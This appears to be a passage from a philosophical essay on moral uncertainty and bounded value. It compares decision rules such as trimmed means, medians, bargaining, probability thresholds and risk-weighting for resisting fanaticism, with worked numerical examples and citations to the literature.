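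Applied to caps, this approach means considering only gambles whose average value is finite. With α = 0.6, for instance, a person could consider every gamble with a power-law exponent above 0.4. But if she gives even a tiny credence to a gamble having an exponent of 0.3, the gamble she actually faces has infinite value, because the heaviest tail eventually dominates the mixture. A commenter on the post similarly objects that some people do give positive credence to such gambles and have preferences about them, so a theory that leaves those gambles out doesn't describe all of those people's preferences. The author replies that no theory can cover everything and still satisfy all the principles that sound reasonable.

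Another option is to give up only the infinite version of independence. Tarsney (2023) reports in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that Zachary Goodsell has constructed a consistent decision theory that allows unbounded utility and keeps many of the core principles of expected utility theory. One could also argue that each of Lin's choices was reasonable when she made it, and that rationality doesn't require a person's choices at different times to fit together. Russell and Isaacs respond that this defense would weaken the case for the finite version just as much.

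Russell and Isaacs are unsure whether to accept their principle, because some preferences that violate it look entirely sensible. They discuss two examples. McGee argues that if utility is bounded, there must be some future time such that we should trade a thousand years of utter happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. In the other example, for any positive probability, there is some number of extra years large enough that Methuselah would give up a dollar for that chance of living them.

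An average over caps with an infinite expected cap fits Methuselah's preferences, because a large enough prize can make up for any improbability, but McGee's example is still a problem for it. If every cap is finite, the value of the next unit always falls towards zero, so a fixed benefit such as a thousand happy years eventually becomes worth less than a Snickers bar, even when the total value has no ceiling. Only someone with some credence in the linear view can avoid this.

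Beckstead and Thomas object that timid views can require absurd caution even when no small probabilities are involved. In their example, two options depend on a fair coin flip. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is extremely close to the upper limit on value, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happiness. But an average can be bounded without requiring this much caution. With α = 1.1, 10^10 years are worth 10 and 10^80 years are worth almost 11, so the extra years are worth nearly as much as the first year.

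A bound may also do less to prevent fixation on small probabilities than its supporters hope. Tarsney points out that real choices are more often between a certain improvement to whatever happens and a slight shift in probability from a terrible outcome to a wonderful one, and rarely between a sure thing and a long shot. We might want some certain improvement always to beat a small enough shift. Tarsney proves that this is impossible if every outcome could be better, a better sure outcome is always preferable to a worse one, and preferences never run in a circle.

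This result doesn't apply to a single theory with an abrupt cap, because nothing is better than reaching the cap, but it does apply to an average over infinitely many caps, even when that average is bounded. With caps of 1.5^n, the average never reaches 3. Suppose humanity will create 3,325 units of good unless it goes extinct, and the risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000. Halving that risk adds about 0.00015 to the average value. Adding one unit of good for certain, whether or not humanity survives, adds only about 0.0001, because an extra unit is worth almost nothing if the other 3,325 exist. Someone who uses the bounded average should therefore reduce the risk. Someone who holds the linear view should choose the extra unit, since halving the risk would add only 0.17 units on average.

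## Decision rules that keep the result bounded

Changing the scale is one way to keep an average over caps bounded. Someone who wants to keep her credences and the common-unit scale can instead use a decision rule other than maximising expected choiceworthiness.

To compare the alternatives, suppose a person's tail exponent is 1 and her lowest possible cap is 1 unit. Then her credence that the cap lies above t is 1/t. Under ordinary averaging, x units are worth 1 + ln x, which grows without bound.

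### Ignoring improbable theories

The simplest change is to ignore theories that are too improbable. This person's credence in caps above a million units is one in a million. If she ignores those caps, her average never exceeds 13.8, because only six orders of magnitude remain and each adds about 2.3 to the expected cap.

Any particular threshold is hard to justify. With α = 1, the choice makes little difference, since lowering the threshold to one in a billion raises the ceiling only to 20.7. With α = 0.5, the ceiling is roughly 1 divided by the threshold, so the same change raises it from a million to a billion. In that case, her choice of threshold determines how much value there can be.

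The result also depends on how finely she divides the theories. Suppose she ignores any theory with a credence below one in a million. If she counts each order of magnitude as one theory, she keeps caps up to a million. If she counts caps between 1 and 2 units as one theory, caps between 2 and 3 as another, and so on, she keeps only caps up to 1,000, and her ceiling falls to 6.9. If she counts every exact cap as a separate theory, each has zero credence and she ignores them all. She can avoid this problem by ignoring the highest caps as a group, as in the original calculation. That works because caps have a natural order, which moral theories in general do not.

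Even then, she treats a million utopias and 10^22 utopias as equally good, although no theory ranks the million higher and some rank it lower. She could use the ignored theories to break ties, but she would still refuse the slightest risk to the first million utopias, however many more she might gain.

Baker reports several objections to ignoring small probabilities in general. One is that it would treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certainty of winning a penny as a sure penny. Other critics argue that the practice either conflicts with dominance reasoning or exposes people to a series of trades that leaves them worse off. They also argue that it either fails to prevent fanaticism or makes preferences circular.

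Some decision theorists appeal to knowledge instead of a threshold. They hold that a person can disregard a possibility she knows to be false, even if she gives it some credence. Baker replies that we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false, partly because knowledge requires a margin for error. If someone rejects a theory because its stakes are at least k times normal, she could easily have made the same judgement about a theory whose stakes were slightly lower, and been wrong.

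This shows only that she can't know exactly where the false caps begin. If the true cap is 100 units, perhaps she can know that it isn't 10^30, and that would be enough for a ceiling. But to know this, she would need evidence that distinguishes very high caps from low ones, and intuitions about gambles provide little.

### Medians and trimmed averages

Statisticians often use medians or trimmed averages to reduce the influence of extreme values. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) propose doing the same with moral theories. Their Highest Median rule scores each option by the credence-weighted median of the values that the theories assign to it. For each option, their Highest k-trimmed Mean rule sets aside the theories that value it most and those that value it least, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages over the rest. The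 fraction k can be zero or more, but must be less than one half.

The median cap for our person is 2 units, so the median rule gives x units the value min(x, 2). The theory with the median cap also gives the median value for any gamble over amounts of good, because a higher cap never lowers a gamble's value. She therefore acts like someone certain that the cap is 2. If she instead trims 1% of her credence at each end, she keeps caps between about 1.01 and 100, and her average never exceeds 4.7. Trimming one in a million at each end gives almost the same result as ignoring only the highest one in a million, since the lowest caps contribute very little.

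Szabo and colleagues also define fanaticism formally. They call a group of theories dominant if it alone gives the same ranking of the options as all the theories together, while the remaining theories would give a different one. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options a person starts with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that form a dominant group. A rule is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k between zero and one half.

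Maximising expected choiceworthiness is provably Pascalian. The trimmed mean is fanatical for any credence above k, but not for credences up to k. The median is not fanatical for any credence below one half.

For example, under ordinary averaging, our person should give up a sure unit for a 1% chance of 10^43 units, because the gamble is worth 1.0001 units. The gamble is better only if the cap is above 100. She gives those caps 1% credence, so they form a dominant group. Trimming 1% at each end removes them, and she keeps the sure unit.

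But the median does not reflect how much is at stake. Suppose someone has 51% credence in a cap at one solar system's worth of flourishing and 49% in a cap at a billion galaxies' worth. Under the median rule, she should keep one solar system for certain rather than accept a 99.9% chance of the billion galaxies. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem a serious drawback, and suggest that a moderate amount of trimming is probably the best compromise. But a moderate k is as hard to choose as a probability threshold, and has a similar effect, because when α = 1 no good beyond 1/k units counts.

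### Following the most credible theory

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended another proposal, which is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible. If credence is spread continuously over possible caps, no theory is most credible, because each exact cap has zero credence.

She could follow the theory whose cap her credence is most concentrated around, but which theory that is depends on how she describes them. If she describes each theory by its cap, her credence is most concentrated at a cap of 1. Following that theory means that no good beyond the first unit counts, although she is certain that the cap is above 1. If she instead describes each theory by the share of all possible value that the first unit provides, which is 1 divided by the cap, then with α = 1 her credence is spread evenly over shares between zero and one, and no theory stands out.

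Grouping the caps doesn't help much. Half her credence lies above 2 units and half below, so if she divides the lower half into two theories and leaves the upper half whole, "a cap above 2" becomes her favourite. She could count two theories as one if they give the same verdict on every choice she might face. That would merge all caps too high for her to reach, but she gives those almost no credence, and the rest would remain divided as before.

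Even with only two theories, the rule can give strange results. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone with 51% credence that one option is slightly better than another and 49% credence that it is enormously worse. The rule tells her to choose the first option.

### Bargaining among theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore treating moral theories like parties to a negotiation. This approach needs a disagreement point, which represents what would happen if the theories failed to reach a deal. It adapts John Nash's bargaining solution. For each theory, we take the amount by which an option improves on the disagreement point and raise it to the power of the person's credence in that theory. We then multiply the results and choose the option with the highest product. This is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average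 of the logarithm of the improvement.

We can apply this to caps by letting the disagreement point be a future with no good in it. With α = 1, the expected logarithm of the value of x units is 1 − 1/x. This never exceeds 1, so the product never exceeds e, about 2.72. For other power-law tails the limit is e^(1/α), which is 7.4 for α = 0.5 and about 22,000 for α = 0.1. The product is unbounded only if the expected logarithm of the cap is infinite. That can happen when credence falls more slowly than any power, as with the earlier example S(t) = 1/(1 + log10 t).

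Bargaining also avoids the problem of choosing a scale. If we multiply all of one theory's values by ten, every option's product changes by the same factor, so the best option stays the same. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) count this as an advantage in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. In their version, an imaginary representative of each theory controls a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Plant (2022) explored this idea in *Wheeling and dealing*. The disagreement point is what happens if the representatives each spend their own shares. Low caps take few resources to reach, so representatives of low-cap theories could readily agree to gamble most of the resources if enough stayed safe to reach their caps.

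However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining is still somewhat vulnerable to fanaticism. Suppose a person has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another. Option A scores 1 on the favoured theory and 0 on the other, while option B scores 0 and 1. If the disagreement point scores −1,000 on the favoured theory and −1 on the other, the rule selects B. On the favoured theory, both options improve on disagreement by about 1,000, so the difference between them hardly affects that theory's part of the product. On the other theory, B's improvement is twice A's.

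The disagreement point therefore matters a great deal, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely compelling way to choose it. It could be the worst available result on each theory, a lottery that selects each theory's best option with probability equal to the credence in that theory, or doing nothing.

They also show that the result depends on whether a person considers her choices separately or together. In their example, Jenny is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Under bargaining, she should toss a coin for each decision if she treats them separately. If she treats them as one, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, because each theory then prevails on the question that is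 more important under that theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant agree that a theory should have more influence over the choices that have higher stakes under it, but someone who doesn't know what choices lie ahead can't easily apply that.

Another drawback of bargaining is that it can treat a compromise and a coin toss as equally good. If two theories disagree about which charity is better, and value increases in proportion to spending, splitting the money evenly is no better than giving it all to one charity at random. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one form of expected choiceworthiness. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

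### Risk aversion across theories

A person could also be averse to moral risk, the risk that comes from not knowing which moral theory is true. Dietrich and Jabarian distinguish four kinds of expected value, which treat moral and factual risk differently. The standard kind averages the theories' evaluations of the whole gamble. The ex-post kind averages the values that the theories give to final outcomes. The ex-ante kind combines moral and factual uncertainty into a single gamble over levels of value, then averages the theories' evaluations of that gamble. The reverse kind does the same for each outcome separately, using a gamble that includes only moral uncertainty.

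In one example, a person is evenly split between two risk-averse theories. The first option has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The second option gives equal chances of an outcome worth 4 on both theories and an outcome worth 0 on both. Because of the risk, the second option is worth only 1 on each theory.

| Kind of expected value | Only moral risk | Only factual risk |
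|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-post | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-ante | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | 1 | 2 |

Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all four kinds of expected value agree if and only if the person is certain that the correct theory values a gamble at the expected value of its outcomes. All the capped theories considered here value gambles this way. Choosing a different kind therefore leaves her average at 1 + ln x, and any aversion to moral risk must come from something other than the theories.

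One source of the bound is a bounded curve applied to each theory's values before averaging. Baker uses the curve 100 × tanh(v/100), where v is an option's choiceworthiness on a theory. Suppose a moderate theory with a credence of 0.99999 scores two options at 10 and 5, and a fanatical theory with the remaining credence scores them at 5 and 1,000,000. Ordinary averaging gives about 10 and 15, so the option favored by the fanatical theory ranks higher. With the curve, the averages are 9.97 and 5, so the option favored by the moderate theory ranks higher. For our person, the same curve gives a ceiling of about 5.4.

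The curve can hide real differences in stakes, though. In another of Baker's examples, a person has 49% credence in a theory on which one option is better by 100,000, and 51% in a theory on which the other is better by 10,000. It seems she should act on the larger difference, but the curve turns both into almost exactly 100, so she acts on the smaller one. She could raise the bound, but the problem would recur at higher stakes. With α = 1, at least, she can raise the bound a lot without raising the ceiling much, since a bound of a million raises it only to 14.6.

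Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory transforms probabilities instead of values. A risk-averse person might square the probability of getting at least each amount of value, so a 50% chance of 10 units, and otherwise nothing, is worth 2.5 units instead of 5. If our person squares her credences in this way, the value of the next unit falls from 1/t to 1/t², and her average is at most 2. But squaring only doubles the tail exponent, so the average is still unbounded if α is 0.5 or less. Baker points out that, more generally, a theory with high enough stakes still dominates if the transformation never reduces small probabilities to zero. If the transformation does reduce them to zero, it faces the same objections as ignoring small probabilities.

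### The cost of refusing long shots

The table shows how cautious each rule makes the person with α = 1. It gives the lowest chance of an unlimited amount of good that she would accept in place of one sure unit, when these are her only two options and she can't toss a coin between them. Under ordinary averaging, she would accept any chance above zero.

| Rule | Lowest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
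| Ignore the highest caps, with one in a million of her credence | 7% |
| Apply Baker's curve to each theory's value for the gamble | 14% |
| Apply Baker's curve to each outcome's value on each theory | 19% |
| Trim 1% of credence at each end | 21% |
| Bargain, with no good as the disagreement point | 37% |
| Take the median | 50% |
| Square her credences | 50% |

The two rows for Baker's curve differ because one penalises only moral risk and the other penalises factual risk as well.

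Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives an argument against any rule that is cautious in this way. Suppose one option creates one happy life for certain, and another has a 1% chance of creating 101. Neither affects a distant planet, which has a 1% chance of being empty and a 0.99% chance of holding each number of happy lives from 1 to 100. We can set up the case so that the long shot pays off exactly when the planet is empty. For every number from 2 to 101, the long shot then gives a slightly higher chance that the universe contains at least that many happy lives. The long shot is therefore better for the universe as a whole, and if the planet shouldn't affect the choice, it is also better when we ignore the planet. With larger prizes, the same reasoning works for any chance, however small.

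A person who refuses the long shot must therefore let the distant planet affect her choice or accept an option that is worse for the universe by stochastic dominance. Defenders of bounded rules can reply that nobody can keep both principles in every case. Kosonen compares a St Petersburg game, which creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, with a version that creates one life fewer for each outcome. Playing the better game both here and on a distant planet should be better than playing the worse game in both places. But if both copies of the better game use the same coin tosses, they create 4, 8, 16 or more lives in total, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the two copies of the worse game are linked so that exactly one of them creates a single life, they produce the same totals with the same chances. This reply is incomplete because the argument for long shots uses only gambles with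 finitely many outcomes, where the two principles are consistent.

### Doubt about the bound

Someone who is unsure where value is capped can hardly be certain where her own curve should level off, or whether she should use one at all. Baker notes that this person would be unsure which decision rule is correct and would need some way to choose between them. If she averages over the rules, the stakes under expected choiceworthiness grow with the stakes of the most extreme moral theory, while the stakes under a bounded curve barely change, so the extreme theory dominates her decision again. Baker doesn't conclude that this person must follow the extreme theory, because there is no established theory of how to weigh decision rules against each other.

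Suppose she cuts off every theory's value at a bound B, so that an outcome's value is the smallest of x, the cap and B. Suppose also that she is unsure about B, that her credences about B and the cap are independent, and that rules with different bounds agree about the value of the first unit. Then the bound works like an uncertain amount of good in a gamble, so the two tail exponents add up. Doubt about the bound therefore never makes her average grow faster than it did without a bound. Her average has a ceiling only if the exponents sum to more than 1. With α = 1 and a tail exponent of 0.1 for B, the ceiling is 11.

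Any credence in having no bound also removes the ceiling. Suppose she has 99% credence in a bound of 100 and 1% in ordinary averaging. With α = 1, 10^22 units are worth about 6.1, compared with 5.6 under the bound alone, so the doubt hardly matters for amounts humanity could reach. With α = 0.5, they are worth about two billion, compared with 19 under the bound alone.

She might then ask whether to average over these rules or apply another bound. Suppose that at every further level she has 99% credence in capping the previous level's result at 100, and 1% in leaving it alone. An amount of good first valued at 1,100 exceeds the cap by 1,000. After one more level the excess is 10, and after two it is 0.1. The average is unbounded at every level, but the value of each amount of good approaches a limit of at most 100. An endless series of doubts can therefore lead to a bounded answer, though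 it may not if she becomes ever more confident at higher levels that no cap applies.

A requirement of rationality might stop the regress sooner. If the axioms that imply bounded utility apply to a person's overall preferences, those preferences must be bounded, no matter how many levels of doubt they reflect. Baker objects that we can't be certain of such a requirement, since it seems rationally permissible to value each extra happy day equally and to be neutral about risk. But a requirement can apply even to people who doubt it. For example, being 10% confident that circular preferences are rationally permissible doesn't make it permissible to have slightly circular ones.

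Baker calls the general form of this reply hard externalism, the view that people should follow the correct decision theory whatever they believe about it. This stops the regress, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know which theory is correct. It also fits awkwardly with averaging over moral theories, which was meant to guide people who don't know which moral theory is correct. Defenders of hard externalism have to explain why doubt about morality affects what a person ought to do but doubt about rationality doesn't.

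Even if rationality requires a bound, it doesn't determine how high the bound must be. Our person could meet the requirement by cutting off her average at 1,000, far above the 51.7 it reaches at 10^22 units, without changing any of her choices within humanity's reach.
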